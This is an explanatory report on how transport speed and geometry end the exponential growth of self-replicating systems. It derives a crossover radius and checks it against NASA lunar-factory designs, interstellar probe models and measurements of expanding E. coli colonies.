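# How fast a self-replicating industry could spread over the Earth: transport limits and the end of exponential growth

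## What has to move when something copies itself

A replicator is anything that makes working copies of itself from materials around it. Bacteria and computer worms are replicators. A set of factories would be one too if together they could dig the ore, refine it, shape the parts and assemble every machine in the set. No one has yet built a self-replicating industry that runs without people, but engineers have drawn up designs for one since at least 1980, and there are several recent estimates of how fast an economy could grow once machines did all of its work.

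Those estimates usually come out as a doubling time, the months or years the whole industry takes to make a second one like it. An industry that kept doubling every year would be a thousand times larger after ten years and a million times larger after twenty, and a few more doublings would use up the planet. But copies take up room, and by the millionth factory, new ones have to stand a long way from the first. They must be carried there and then supplied with ore and power. The doubling time governs growth while this transport is quick compared with building, and the speed of transport governs it afterward.

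### Replicators, doubling times and growth rates

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, sort manufacturing systems by what they can make and put nearly all of today's industrial machinery in the class that can make only things other than itself. A car plant, for example, doesn't make car plants. But the whole network of mines, steelworks, power stations and machine shops, with its workers, does produce more of itself. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a NASA summer study, note that an economy of machines and people can also replicate. Whether a system counts as a replicator therefore depends on what one includes in it.

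In an example from the same NASA study, a row of robots is finished except that each lacks a fuse. The first working robot plugs a fuse into its neighbour, which starts up, so in a loose sense the first has copied itself within seconds. This doesn't show how fast an industry could grow, because another industry built the robots and delivered them to the row. The line around a self-replicating system has to include anything an outsider would otherwise make and deliver, or the outsider's growth will set the pace.

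The doubling time, T, is the time in which numbers double under unhindered growth. After n doublings, one replicator has become 2ⁿ. OpenStax's *How Microbes Grow*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a cell that divides every 30 minutes. After 48 divisions in a day, the single cell has become about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ cells. This growth is exponential, meaning that its rate is proportional to the number already present, so the doubling time stays constant.

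Many authors quote a growth rate, r, in place of a doubling time. If numbers grow as e^(rt), they have doubled once e^(rT) = 2, so rT equals the natural logarithm of 2, and

r = 0.693 / T

Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives figures in both forms, which allows a check. He uses US input-output tables (government accounts of what each industry buys from every other) to work out how fast an economy with free labour could grow if it put all of its output back into growth. With plant running as it does now, he gets a rate of 0.61 a year. Dividing 0.693 by 0.61 gives 1.1 years, the doubling time he lists beside it. (A rate of 0.61 does not mean 61% growth a year, by the way. The growth compounds continuously and comes to 84% over a full year.)

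| Replicator | Doubling time T | Growth rate r | Time to grow a million-fold (20 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, best laboratory conditions (OpenStax) | 20 minutes | 2.1 per hour | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| *M. leprae*, the leprosy bacterium (OpenStax) | 14 days | 0.05 per day | 280 days |
| Industry with free labour, every plant running every hour (Binder) | 0.50 years | 1.38 per year | 10 years |
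| Industry with free labour, plant running as at present (Binder) | 1.1 years | 0.61 per year | 23 years |

The last column assumes that nothing slows the growth. Even T depends on the surroundings. *E. coli* that doubles in 20 minutes in a good broth may need several days in a harsh environment, according to OpenStax. T also depends on who or what does the building. The world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently, according to *The industrial explosion*, an essay that tentatively estimates a doubling time of about a year for robots that build robots.

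The time it takes to build one copy need not equal the doubling time, and Freitas and Merkle work through the cases. If every new machine starts copying itself as soon as it is finished, numbers double every building cycle. If it must first spend a cycle maturing, like the rabbits in Fibonacci's puzzle, numbers grow only 1.62-fold per cycle and take 1.44 cycles to double. If each lathe in a half-built factory starts work as soon as it is in place, growth approaches 2.72-fold per cycle and doubling takes about 0.69 of a cycle. After 20 cycles, there are roughly ten thousand machines if each must mature first, a million if each starts copying when finished, and half a billion if each part starts work once installed. A cycle spent in transit before a machine can start work slows growth as much as a cycle spent maturing.

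### Materials, offspring and energy

For growth to continue, materials have to come in, offspring have to go out, and energy has to reach the machines. Freitas and Gilbreath describe two factories for the Moon in enough detail to show all three flows.

The first is a single disc that grows outward. It starts as a 100-ton "seed" 120 metres across, which the designers assumed could make another 100 tons of its own components in a year. Robots strip-mine the lunar soil from a circular pit around the disc and haul it in for processing. They then haul the slag back out to fill the inner edge of the pit, and other robots pave the filled ground so the disc can expand over it. The useless part of the soil is therefore hauled twice. The designers chose a circle because it has the shortest perimeter for its area and keeps distances inside the factory small. Energy hardly has to travel, because a roof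 of solar cells covers the whole platform and spreads with it.

In the second design, separate factories stand side by side in a field. Trucks carry the parts for a new factory from the parent's depot to a building site, where mobile construction machines put them together. Besides its ordinary products, each factory makes as much solar generating equipment as its offspring will need. The team ruled out a single large power source such as a nuclear plant because it would be too massive and too hard to copy. The reference design assumes a central solar station that covers tens of square kilometres, and no other factory can stand on ground covered by solar cells. The choice of energy source therefore partly determines how far apart the copies are.

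These flows are much heavier for some replicators than for others. Copies of a computer worm weigh nothing, travel over existing cables, and run on computers that their owners already supply with power, while an industry has to move materials such as steel.

Freight transport is usually measured in tonne-kilometres. Eurostat's *Glossary:Tonne-kilometre* defines one as the transport of one tonne of goods, including packaging, over one kilometre. Ten tonnes over 100 kilometres make 1,000 tonne-kilometres, and so does one tonne over 1,000 kilometres. Eurostat counts only the distance within the reporting country's territory, so a sum of these national figures leaves out the high seas. Haulage, meaning mass times distance, is a better measure of a transport system's capacity than tonnage, because a truck can make many more trips on a short route than on a long one.

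Haulage also grows faster than the industry it serves. Suppose the lunar disc doubled every year for 20 years and kept the same mass per square metre. Its radius would grow from 60 metres to about 60 kilometres, and it would cover about 12,000 square kilometres. If the soil still came from a pit around the rim, a million times as many tonnes would have to travel about a thousand times as far, so haulage would increase about a billion times.

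### Four conditions for continued exponential growth

Freitas and Merkle set out what a population of replicators needs in order to go on growing exponentially:

1. Abundant inputs of material, energy and information.
2. Free disposal of waste material and waste energy, so that neither interferes with further copying.
3. No geometric constraint on where the replicators, or the facilities that support them, can stand or move.
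4. Low mortality. Replicators must on average live long enough to mature and make a copy, and no predator, built-in program or outside authority may hold them back.

When any one of these fails, growth may slow to some power of time, or stop. Bacteria face the same limits. CCBC's *Bacterial Growth and Microbial Metabolism*, a set of college course notes, lists space to grow, enough nutrients and a way to get rid of waste as requirements for their geometric increase. These match the first three conditions. In a closed flask, nutrient supply and waste removal fail together. OpenStax describes how nutrients run down and wastes build up until as many cells die as divide, and the count levels off. To keep a culture growing, microbiologists use a chemostat, a vessel that takes in fresh broth and drains off the old at the same rate. This transport restores both conditions.

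The question of how fast a replicating industry could spread over the Earth concerns the third condition, and the first only so far as inputs have to be carried. Ore may be abundant but 2,000 kilometres from the factory. Waste heat, exhausted mines, sabotage and regulation could each slow or end growth. An estimate that leaves them out gives a minimum time, and real growth may well take longer.

### Why the interior of a block of tiles stops mattering

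We can picture each factory as a square tile on a very large floor. A tile takes one building cycle to make a copy, and it can place the copy only on an empty square that shares a side with it. The first few tiles have free squares beside them, so the number of tiles doubles each cycle. Then copies fill the squares around the early tiles, which can no longer place new ones.

Freitas and Merkle quote an analysis by Taneja and Walsh in which triangular units stop doubling after only three generations, square ones after four and hexagonal ones after five. For one layout of squares, the number of units after n cycles is 2n² − 6n + 8, which the table below compares with free doubling.

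| Building cycles | Free doubling | Square tiles, neighbours only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 28 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 148 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 688 |

The reason is easiest to see in a filled square of 1,000 tiles by 1,000. It holds a million tiles, of which 3,996 lie along the edge. The other 996,004 have four occupied neighbours each and nowhere to put a copy, so for the purpose of growth they might as well not exist. If every edge tile makes one copy, the block grows by 0.4% in a cycle. A block 100 tiles on a side would grow by 4%, and one of 10 by 36%. At that pace the million-tile block needs about 207 cycles to double, where a free population needs one. Growth that takes place only at the outer edge, or frontier, is surface-limited growth: numbers rise as the square of time on a plane, and as the cube of time in a volume. (Bacterial colonies on a dish are a measured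 case, though there the growing part is a rim with some width to it.)

The interior tiles could still turn out copies as fast as ever if something carried the copies to the edge, at most 500 tiles away. With fast enough carriers, the third condition holds again and the whole block keeps doubling. But for one million tiles to become two million in a single cycle, each side of the square has to move outward by 207 tile widths. That distance grows by a factor of 1.41 with each doubling, to 293 and then 414, while the vehicles get no faster. At some size, called the crossover radius, exponential growth would require the frontier to move faster than transport allows.

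### What the estimate needs, in working order

1. **Doubling time.** This comes first because every other quantity is fast or slow only in comparison with it. A truck that covers 500 kilometres a day is quick for an industry that doubles in a year, and hopeless for one that doubles in an hour.
2. **Where offspring may settle.** They may have to stand beside the parent, or they may be free to go anywhere on land, and each will take up a certain amount of ground. The lunar planners fixed this in advance. In one of their plans every factory builds three others and then stops, which gives a field of 40 after three generations, and they insisted on careful planning so that the field would not run out of space or materials.
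3. **Vehicle speed.** No frontier can advance for long faster than the machines that carry offspring to it.
4. **Haulage capacity.** Fast vehicles are little help if there are too few of them. The fleet and its roads are also part of the replicator, so they have to double along with everything else.
5. **Transit delay.** This is the time in which materials or machines are committed but still on the way and producing nothing. Binder allows that commodities may take several months to reach the place where they are useful. Such a delay lengthens the doubling time itself, which sends the estimator back to the first line for another pass.
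6. **Location of materials.** It comes last because it can change every distance in the lines above. The lunar disc digs its soil at its own rim. On Earth, rich copper ore lies in a limited number of places, and a factory a continent away has to wait for a shipment or make do with poorer rock nearby.

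## Find the size at which exponential growth must end

The crossover radius is the radius beyond which exponential growth would require the frontier to move faster than transport allows. Calculating it requires the growth rate r and the top speed v.

### The speed the frontier needs

Suppose replicators occupy a disc of radius R, with the same number on every square kilometre. Their number is proportional to the area, πR². If the frontier moves outward at speed u, the disc gains a ring of length 2πR and width u in each unit of time. As a share of the area it already had, the gain is 2πRu / πR², or 2u/R. Exponential growth needs that share to stay equal to r, so

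u = rR / 2

A disc that doubles every year therefore needs a frontier speed of 35 kilometres a year when its radius is 100 kilometres, and 350 kilometres a year when its radius is 1,000. Once u reaches v, the frontier can't speed up any further. Setting u equal to v gives the crossover radius:

R = 2v / r = 2.9 vT

This is 2.9 times the distance a vehicle covers in one doubling time. For a ball, the same steps give a gain of 3u/R and a crossover radius of 3v/r, or 4.3 vT.

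The formula no longer includes the density of replicators, so a dense industry and a sparse one reach the limit at the same radius, although the dense one needs more doublings to get there.

The formula gives an upper limit on the size at which exponential growth ends, because growth starts to slow somewhat before the disc reaches the crossover radius. A vehicle leaving the centre takes 2.9 doubling times to travel that distance, and it will never catch a frontier that is moving away at the vehicle's own speed. Machines made deep inside the disc therefore reach the frontier late or not at all.

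### Published versions of the same limit

Several authors have done this calculation for a civilisation spreading among the stars, limited by the speed of light. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, follow the world's demand for energy as it outgrows the Earth and then the Sun. Their equations contain the radius 3c/r, where c is the speed of light and r is the annual growth rate of demand. This radius is 300 light-years at 1% growth and 20 light-years at 15%, which they give as the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand.

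*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) revisits a 1975 calculation by the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner. He found that a population growing at 2% a year would have to spread at the speed of light once it had filled a radius of about 50 parsecs, or 160 light-years, compared with the 150 light-years the formula gives.

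*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) describes a third version, by McInnes in 2002, who called the limiting sphere the "light cage". With 1% growth and a starting sphere the size of the Earth, he calculated a radius of 300 light-years, reached after 8,000 years. The coefficients that Nachtrieb and Smith list imply only about 4,400 years for the same radius and growth rate. The times differ because the assumed densities differ. McInnes's figure matches a population that fills space as densely as it filled the starting sphere, which takes 116 doublings. Nachtrieb and Smith's civilisation only has to grow until it uses the light of every star in the sphere, which takes 63 doublings from today's energy demand. An estimator therefore needs to know the density to work out when growth reaches the crossover radius, but not to find the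 radius itself.

The date depends much less on the speed cap. Mullan and Haqq-Misra note that if the top speed is a fraction β of the speed of light, the radius shrinks by the same fraction and the limit arrives sooner by (3/r) ln(1/β). Halving the top speed therefore brings the crossover forward by three doubling times in a ball and two on a disc. For an industry that spreads over a disc and doubles every year, a factor-of-two error in vehicle speed moves the date by two years.

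### Growth after the crossover

From this point, the frontier advances at a constant speed v and growth is surface-limited, so the industry's size increases as the square of time on a disc and the cube of time in a ball. On the disc, its relative growth rate is 2v/R, which falls as the radius R increases.

The slowdown is mild at first. The first doubling after the crossover takes 1.2 times the old doubling time, the second 1.7 times and the third 2.4 times. Each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. The first ten together take 89 of the old doubling times, when they would have taken ten without the cap. An estimate that ignores the crossover may therefore be only slightly wrong for the first doubling or two but badly wrong after that.

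### The same calculation on a globe

A disc thousands of kilometres across no longer behaves like a flat one, because the Earth curves and the frontier eventually gets shorter. Let a be the radius of the globe, and let θ be the angle at its centre between the starting point and the frontier. At 90° the replicators cover half the globe, and at 180° the frontier closes on the opposite point. The area behind the frontier is 2πa²(1 − cos θ), and the frontier itself is a circle of length 2πa sin θ. At capped speed, the growth rate per head is

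v × 2πa sin θ / 2πa²(1 − cos θ) = (v/a) cot(θ/2)

For small angles this reduces to the flat result, 2v/R. At half coverage, the cotangent is 1 and the rate is v/a; the flat formula gives a value 27% too high. If a population's unhindered growth rate is above v/a, transport will limit it before it has covered half the globe.

The Earth's radius, a, is 6,371 kilometres. A cargo ship at 14 knots has a speed, v, of 26 kilometres an hour, so v/a is 0.0041 per hour, which corresponds to a doubling time of 170 hours. Shipping speed therefore limits growth before half the Earth is covered only if the industry's doubling time is under about 7 days. For aircraft at 900 kilometres an hour, the doubling time must be under about 5 hours.

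The table gives the crossover for four doubling times. The figures were calculated for this report from the formulas above, not taken from published estimates, and assume a smooth, spherical Earth that either vehicle can cross in any direction.

| Doubling time | Ships: crossover radius on flat ground | Ships: share of Earth covered at crossover | Aircraft: crossover radius on flat ground | Aircraft: share of Earth covered at crossover |
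|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 658,000 km | 99.96% | 23 million km | over 99.99% |
| 2 weeks | 25,000 km | 80% | 870,000 km | 99.98% |
| 1 day | 1,800 km | 2% | 62,000 km | 96% |
| 1 hour | 75 km | 0.0035% | 2,600 km | 4% |

The larger radii in the table exceed about 20,000 kilometres, the greatest distance any point on the Earth can be from the start. In those cases, vehicle speed limits growth only near the end, when a short frontier is closing on the last uncovered patch. For an industry that doubles in six months or a year, vehicle speed alone does almost nothing to end exponential growth. A shortage of vehicles may still limit growth, but that is a separate calculation.

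### Average speed and edge speed

Freitas and Gilbreath reached the same conclusion for replicating factories on planets, but their frontier speed looks much too low. They say that for a replication time of about a year, the mean speed of the frontier won't exceed a few metres an hour, even late in the expansion. They let numbers grow as e^(T/t), where T is the elapsed time and t the replication time, so their growth rate is 1/t. If t is one year, a solid frontier that has reached the halfway line must move one planetary radius per year, or about 200 metres an hour on the Moon and 730 on the Earth.

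Their figure is probably a planet's radius divided by the time the whole expansion takes. For the Moon, starting from their 120-metre seed factory, this gives 9 metres an hour. The same calculation gives the roughly 100 metres a second they quote for a shell of factories around the Sun. These speeds are averages, and the frontier moves faster towards the end. On a globe, it covers half of its distance during the last doubling.

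Their conclusion still holds, since almost any ground vehicle can travel at 730 metres an hour. It might not hold for a faster replicator. If t were one day, the same division would give a speed of 11 kilometres an hour for the Earth, which a cargo ship can easily reach, but the frontier at the halfway line would have to move at 265 kilometres an hour.

### Interstellar probes at a tenth of the speed of light

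Freitas's self-reproducing probe is the standard example of the shift in three dimensions. *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration* describes how the probe lands on a rocky moon of a giant planet and spends 500 years building a factory, which then makes one copy of the probe every 500 years. Freitas and Gilbreath, and later Freitas and Merkle, plot the growth of such a population with a replication time of 500 years and a top speed of 10% of light speed.

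With their growth rate of 1/t, the crossover radius is 3 × 0.1 × 500, or 150 light-years. Mullan and Haqq-Misra give the density of stars near the Sun as about 0.14 per cubic parsec, which puts about 57,000 stars inside that radius. If one system in ten is usable, as Freitas and Gilbreath assume, the probes fill all 5,700 usable systems about 4,300 years after the first probe begins copying. Growth is cubic from then on. Filling the space out to 500 light-years takes another 3,500 years, while exponential growth would have taken 1,800.

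The answer depends on what "500 years" means. If numbers double every 500 years, r is smaller and the radius is 216 light-years. If each factory spends its first 500 years maturing, numbers take 720 years to double and the radius is about 310 light-years. In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, Freitas (1980) puts the generation time at around a thousand years. Slower copying makes the crossover radius larger, because it takes longer before exponential growth requires the frontier to move at full speed.

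A very fast replicator would skip the exponential phase. Freitas and Gilbreath also plot a replication time of one year, for which the crossover radius is 0.3 light-years at a tenth of light speed and 3 light-years at light speed. The nearest star is more than 4 light-years away, so travel time would limit the spread from the first flight.

The published curves place the end of exponential growth farther out than 150 light-years. They set the population at time T to the lower of e^(T/t), which describes free growth with time constant t, and (4/3)πd(VT)³, the number of usable systems within reach, where V is the top speed and d is the density of usable systems. With the star density above, the two are equal after about 6,500 years, at 650 light-years. But if the probes had settled every usable system within that radius and were still multiplying exponentially, the frontier would have to move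 at 43% of the speed of light, over four times the probes' top speed.

The second formula gives the distance a probe could have covered if it had flown at top speed since the beginning. The population can follow the curve only if some probes fly past thousands of empty systems early and later ones fill the gaps. Such seeding can keep exponential growth going well past the radius 3v/r, but it contradicts the constant density that Freitas and Gilbreath stipulate. Their curve is a valid upper limit on the population, but a compact population would fall below it much sooner.

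### When offspring can settle only next door

In Taneja and Walsh's analysis, which includes no vehicles, tiles stop doubling after a few generations. As Freitas and Merkle quote it, the analysis assumes that identical units spread symmetrically over a surface that is their only source of material, and that no unit changes shape or moves to a new site. Only triangles, squares and hexagons can fill a plane this way. A triangle stops doubling once it has used its three sides, and a square once it has used its four. A hexagon stops after five generations, because its neighbours close off the sixth side before it can place a copy there.

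Growth then turns quadratic, because the boundary grows only as the square root of the area. Under the formula for squares, 2n² − 6n + 8, each cycle adds four more tiles than the previous cycle did. The leading term, 2n², is the area of a diamond whose corners move out by one tile width per cycle.

The neighbour rule therefore also sets a speed for the frontier, and the method used for the disc works here too. A diamond of 2n² tiles grows at a rate of 2/n per cycle. That rate falls to 0.693, the rate needed to double every cycle, when n is 2.9 and the diamond holds about 17 tiles, close to the 16 at which Taneja and Walsh's squares stop doubling.

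### Two assumptions that are easy to confuse

A cap on vehicle speed and a rule that offspring settle next to their parents each turn exponential growth into growth proportional to the square of time. The two limits take effect at very different sizes, and changes in the industry affect them differently.

| | Cap on vehicle speed | Offspring settle next to their parent |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed of the frontier | Speed of the vehicles | About one unit's width per building cycle |
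| Exponential growth on a plane ends | At a radius of 2.9 vT | After 3 to 5 generations, whatever the doubling time |
| Effect of building twice as fast | Crossover radius halves; the frontier's top speed is unchanged | Frontier moves twice as fast |
| Effect of vehicles twice as fast | Crossover radius and the frontier's top speed both double | None |

The 120-metre lunar factory in the NASA study takes one year to copy itself. If its offspring can travel, rovers can easily keep up with the frontier, and about 32 doublings cover the Moon in about 32 years. If each copy has to stand beside its parent, the frontier moves 120 metres a year and takes some 45,000 years to reach the far side. Applying the neighbour rule to factories that can ship their offspring therefore overestimates the time more than a thousandfold, while assuming truck speeds for units that can't move their offspring underestimates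 it by as much.

The better test of which rule applies is to compare the speed of the edge with the size of a unit and with the speed of the available vehicles. A solid block of factories is weaker evidence, because machines made in the middle may still be able to travel to the edge, and quadratic growth doesn't help because both rules produce it. Many real replicators fall between the two rules, because those in a band behind the edge can still push it outward.

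Parts of the same industry may also follow different rules. For example, trucks might carry machines to any site, while each new site has to draw its power from the one next door. The frontier then moves at the slower of the two speeds, which is the v to use in 2v/r.

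## Measure the growing rim in bacterial colonies

Bacteria that cannot swim still spread over agar, the firm jelly on which laboratories grow them, because each growing cell pushes its neighbours outward, and they push theirs. Cells behind the colony's front therefore help to advance it. The band containing these cells is the growing rim, and its width is w. Biologists have measured growth rate, rim width and front speed in the same strain of *E. coli*, so colonies are a good test of whether front speed follows from local growth.

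### How the rim sets the front speed

Picture a straight stretch of frontier with a rim of width w behind it. Cells in the rim multiply at rate r, and cells farther back no longer push outward. In a short time t, the contents of the rim increase by a fraction rt and need an extra strip of ground rwt wide. The cells behind stay where they are, so the frontier has to move forward by that much. Dividing by t gives the front speed:

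v = rw

If the rim is 20 micrometres wide and its cells grow at a rate of 1 per hour (a doubling time of 42 minutes), the frontier advances by 20 micrometres an hour. Cells at the frontier move at this speed, those halfway back through the rim move at half that speed, and those at the back of the rim do not move.

While a young, disc-shaped colony has a radius R smaller than the rim width w, every cell helps push the frontier outward. The frontier then moves at rR/2, the speed that exponential growth requires. Once R exceeds w, the cells in the middle stop contributing, and the speed becomes rw(1 − w/2R), which rises towards v = rw as the colony gets larger. Growth therefore starts to fall below the exponential rate when R reaches w, and the crossover radius, 2v/r, is 2w. The growth rate r cancels out, so colonies with equally wide rims leave exponential growth at the same size, however fast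 their cells divide.

The microbiologist S. J. Pirt proposed an early version of this picture in 1967. According to *Spatiotemporal development of expanding bacterial colonies driven by emergent mechanical constraints* (Kannan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Pirt treated a colony as a flat pancake that grows only in a band near its leading edge. He suggested that a shortage of glucose or oxygen might limit growth there.

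*Mathematical modeling of filamentous microorganisms*, by Bezzi and Ciliberto, gives v = rw as an empirical rule for fungi and for *Streptomyces*, a bacterium that grows as branching threads. Only the tips of the threads lengthen. Cells behind the tips make building material and send it forward, so the rim extends back to the farthest cells that still supply the tips. When nutrients are scarce, the threads branch less, so there are fewer tips to supply and the rim stays wide. The colony can then advance quickly even at a low growth rate. An industry is more like these threads than like a heap of cells pushing outward, because it has to carry its products to the frontier.

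### Measurements on *E. coli*

In *Spatiotemporal establishment of dense bacterial colonies growing on hard agar* (2019), Warren, Sun and colleagues started each colony from a single cell of EQ59, a strain that cannot swim and makes a fluorescent protein. The cells grew at 37°C on agar containing glucose. Every one to four hours, the team recorded the colony's shape with a confocal microscope, which builds a three-dimensional image from thin optical slices.

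They measured r separately by growing the strain in shaken liquid with the same sugar. They tracked the liquid's cloudiness through a tenfold increase and took the slope of the logarithm of cloudiness against time. On glucose, r was about 1 per hour.

The colony stayed one cell thick for the first 13 hours. At about 14 hours, when its radius was about 75 micrometres, a second layer began to form. From then on, the radius grew at a steady 45.2 micrometres an hour and reached about 500 micrometres at 24 hours. If the area had kept growing exponentially, the radius would have been about 11 millimetres by then. With r at 1 per hour and a front speed of 45.2 micrometres an hour, the crossover radius is 90 micrometres. The second layer appeared a little before the colony reached that radius, as expected if the formula gives an upper limit.

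Warren and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight nutrients, mostly sugars, which gave growth rates between 0.5 and 1 per hour. Front speed rose linearly with the growth rate r, which suggests that the rim keeps roughly the same width. The Fisher-KPP equation, which describes fronts that spread by random movement, predicts that speed rises only as the square root of r. The measured line doesn't quite pass through zero, however, so doubling r more than doubles the speed. The team thinks this is likely because faster-growing cells are longer and wider.

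Kannan and colleagues followed the same strain for about two days on agar at three glucose concentrations. They kept about ten colonies on each dish, typically at least a centimetre apart. Between 15 and 50 hours, the colonies' radii grew at a constant speed, which was similar at all three concentrations.

To see the rim, the team cut out colonies with the agar beneath them, sandwiched them between glass plates and photographed their edges. The outermost cells form a ring one cell thick, and the fluorescence rises sharply where a second layer starts. The ring was about 20 micrometres wide, and its width stayed roughly constant for the first 50 hours. Doubling the glucose did not change the width.

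Li and Potomkin (2026), in *Kinetics of an Expanding Bacterial Colony*, summarize these and earlier experiments as showing about 5 hours of exponential growth from a few cells, followed by a constant front speed for up to about 65 hours. Five hours looks short for a colony that starts from one cell. In simulations by Warren and colleagues, cell numbers grew exponentially for about 10 hours.

A rim of the measured width, 20 micrometres, that grows at 1 per hour should advance at 20 micrometres an hour, which is less than half the speed Warren and colleagues observed. Their simulated colony follows the formula, with a rim about 20 micrometres wide and a front speed of 18 micrometres an hour. But they chose settings, including high friction between cells and agar, that kept the simulated colony small enough to compute.

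In the real colonies, dividing the expansion speed v by the growth rate r implies that growth in a band about 45 micrometres wide drives the advance. Some cells beneath the second layer may still push outward. Where both v and r are available, estimates should use this effective width, v/r, because the width of a visible ring may be wrong by a factor of two.

### Buckling and nutrient depletion

Pirt's explanation for the narrow rim doesn't hold for these colonies. If a lack of glucose limited the rim, extra glucose should have widened it or sped up the frontier, and it did neither. When Kannan and colleagues added nitrate, which *E. coli* can use in place of oxygen, the colonies grew taller but spread no faster. In the team's simulations, cells grew at close to their top rate as far as 120 micrometres from the edge, twice the width of the simulated rim, so cells well behind the rim were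 growing without helping the colony to spread.

Warren and colleagues explain this with mechanics. As cells grow outward, friction with the agar resists them, so pressure builds up from the edge inward. The surface tension of the liquid around the cells holds them flat until the pressure becomes too great, and then the layer buckles. Cells tip upright, and from then on their growth lifts the colony instead of widening it. The width of the rim is the distance from the edge to where the layer buckles. The straight-line relation between speed and growth rate suggests that friction doesn't increase with the speed of the cells, since otherwise faster growth would make the layer buckle closer to the edge. To test the explanation further, the team used softer agar, which they expected to reduce friction, and the colonies spread faster.

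Nutrients do limit how tall the colony gets, because glucose has to diffuse up from the agar through layers of cells that consume it. In the simulations by Kannan and colleagues, cells at the centre of a 15-hour-old colony grew only in the lowest 16 micrometres, and by 50 hours only in the lowest 5. The agar still held about half of its glucose by then, but it could not diffuse through the colony fast enough.

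Cells higher up starve, and many of them die. In liquid culture, starved cells died about ten times faster without oxygen than with it. The team stained real colonies with a dye that marks dead cells and found a dead zone in the interior. This zone grew between 16 and 38 hours, while the frontier was still advancing at full speed.

We can therefore infer little about the interior from a steady front speed. The front of an *E. coli* colony moves at the same speed in the hours after the rim forms, when the interior is growing vigorously upward, and a day later, when much of the interior is starving.

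We also cannot tell from a steady speed what limits the rim. Li and Potomkin modeled the colony as a continuous material because a mature colony contains about a billion cells, and simulations that track each one become too slow. Their equations combine nutrient diffusion, growth that depends on nutrient concentration, and the flow of cells away from high pressure.

For outward spread, they analysed a flat disc, in which cells cannot buckle upward. They still found a ring of fixed thickness at the edge where nutrients are plentiful enough for growth, and a constant rate of expansion at long times. They consider this consistent with the experiments. But nutrient supply sets the ring's width in their disc, much as Pirt supposed, while buckling sets it in the measured colonies. Both mechanisms produce the same straight line on a plot of radius against time, so the plot cannot show whether more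 supplies would speed up the frontier. Finding out requires changing the supplies, as Kannan and colleagues did.

### Crowding without a shortage of nutrients

Simulations show that crowding alone can end exponential growth. *Control of cell colony growth by contact inhibition* (Schnyder, Molina and Yamamoto, 2019) models animal cells that crawl over a surface, and leaves nutrients out of the model. Each cell alternates between crawling and trying to divide, and it divides only if it can stretch far enough to make room for two.

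At first every attempt to divide succeeded, and the colony grew exponentially. Later its edge advanced at a constant speed, and most divisions took place in a ring of constant thickness along that edge. Colonies of dog kidney cells had gone through the same two stages in an earlier experiment.

Schnyder and colleagues also derived a crossover radius of 2.9 vT, where T is the length of the cell cycle. The frontier's top speed, v, was about a quarter of the speed at which a lone cell crawls, and it didn't depend on how often the cells divided. If these cells divided twice as fast, v would stay the same and the rim's width, v/r, would halve. In *E. coli*, v changes with the growth rate and v/r stays roughly constant. A width calculated at one growth rate may therefore be wrong at another, unless one knows what sets the width.

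Crowding doesn't always have this effect. Zhou, Hennes and colleagues (2021), in *Non-equilibrium dynamics of bacterial colonies*, simulated *Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, a bacterium that gathers into round clumps. They supplied nutrients equally everywhere and let crowded cells keep dividing. The radius kept growing exponentially because cells in the middle could push the others outward. Real colonies have done this for about three hours in experiments. Zhou and colleagues expect exponential growth only in small colonies with plenty of nutrients.

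When *E. coli* grows as balls inside soft agar, a shortage of nutrients seems to slow its growth. *Growth of bacteria in 3-d colonies* reports that growth slows gradually as nutrient diffusion becomes limiting, and a model in which nutrient supply is the only limit reproduces this slowdown well.

### When the radius grows only as the square root of time

Many colonies spread more slowly than any of these. The largest body of evidence comes from a 2012 study in which Morten Ernebjerg and Roy Kishony tracked nearly 500 colonies of soil bacteria. *Transition from traveling fronts to diffusion-limited growth in expanding populations* (Brezin, Shaffer and Korolev, 2026) reports that in most of these colonies the radius grew as a power of time, with exponents clustered around 0.5. With an exponent of 0.5, the radius grows as the square root of time, and the area grows only in proportion to time.

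Brezin and colleagues doubt that the pattern comes from drying agar or exhausted nutrients, the explanations others have given for such slow growth. They argue that the soil colonies started at very different times and reached very different sizes, so drying and depletion must have affected them to different degrees. Experiments on baker's yeast and *Bacillus subtilis* also show a clean power law that begins after about ten hours and continues for several days.

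Brezin and colleagues propose that cells need nutrients to move as well as to grow. Their main evidence comes from colonies that other researchers grew from two otherwise identical strains with different fluorescent colours. The strains separate into coloured sectors. The boundaries between sectors shift at the edge, where cells are growing, but stay frozen in the interior. The team therefore modified a standard model of colony growth so that cells spread more slowly where nutrients are scarce. The behaviour of the new model depends on a single number:

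D = D_b n₀² / D_n

Here n₀ is the initial nutrient concentration, D_n measures how fast the nutrient diffuses, and D_b measures how readily the cells spread when they have nutrients. When D is high, the colony spreads easily compared with the nutrient.

If D is above a threshold of about 1, the frontier advances at a constant speed, which is approximately

v = (D − 1) / √D

in units of √(D_n γ n₀), where γ is the rate at which cells consume the nutrient. At D = 2 the speed is 0.71 of this unit, at D = 1.1 it is about 0.10, and at D = 1 it is zero. The colony uses up nutrients in a zone ahead of it, but it moves into fresh agar fast enough to keep that zone from widening.

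Below the threshold, the depleted zone ahead of the colony widens as the square root of time, √t, because that is how far diffusion reaches. The same difference in concentration is then spread over a longer distance, so the flow of nutrients to the colony falls as 1/√t. Since the colony's thickness stays the same, its front speed falls at the same rate. Adding up that speed over time gives a radius that grows as √t.

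Even this growth may not last, because cells need some nutrients just to stay alive and the nutrient concentration at the colony's edge keeps falling. When Brezin and colleagues included this need in their model, the colony grew as the square root of time for a while and then stopped.

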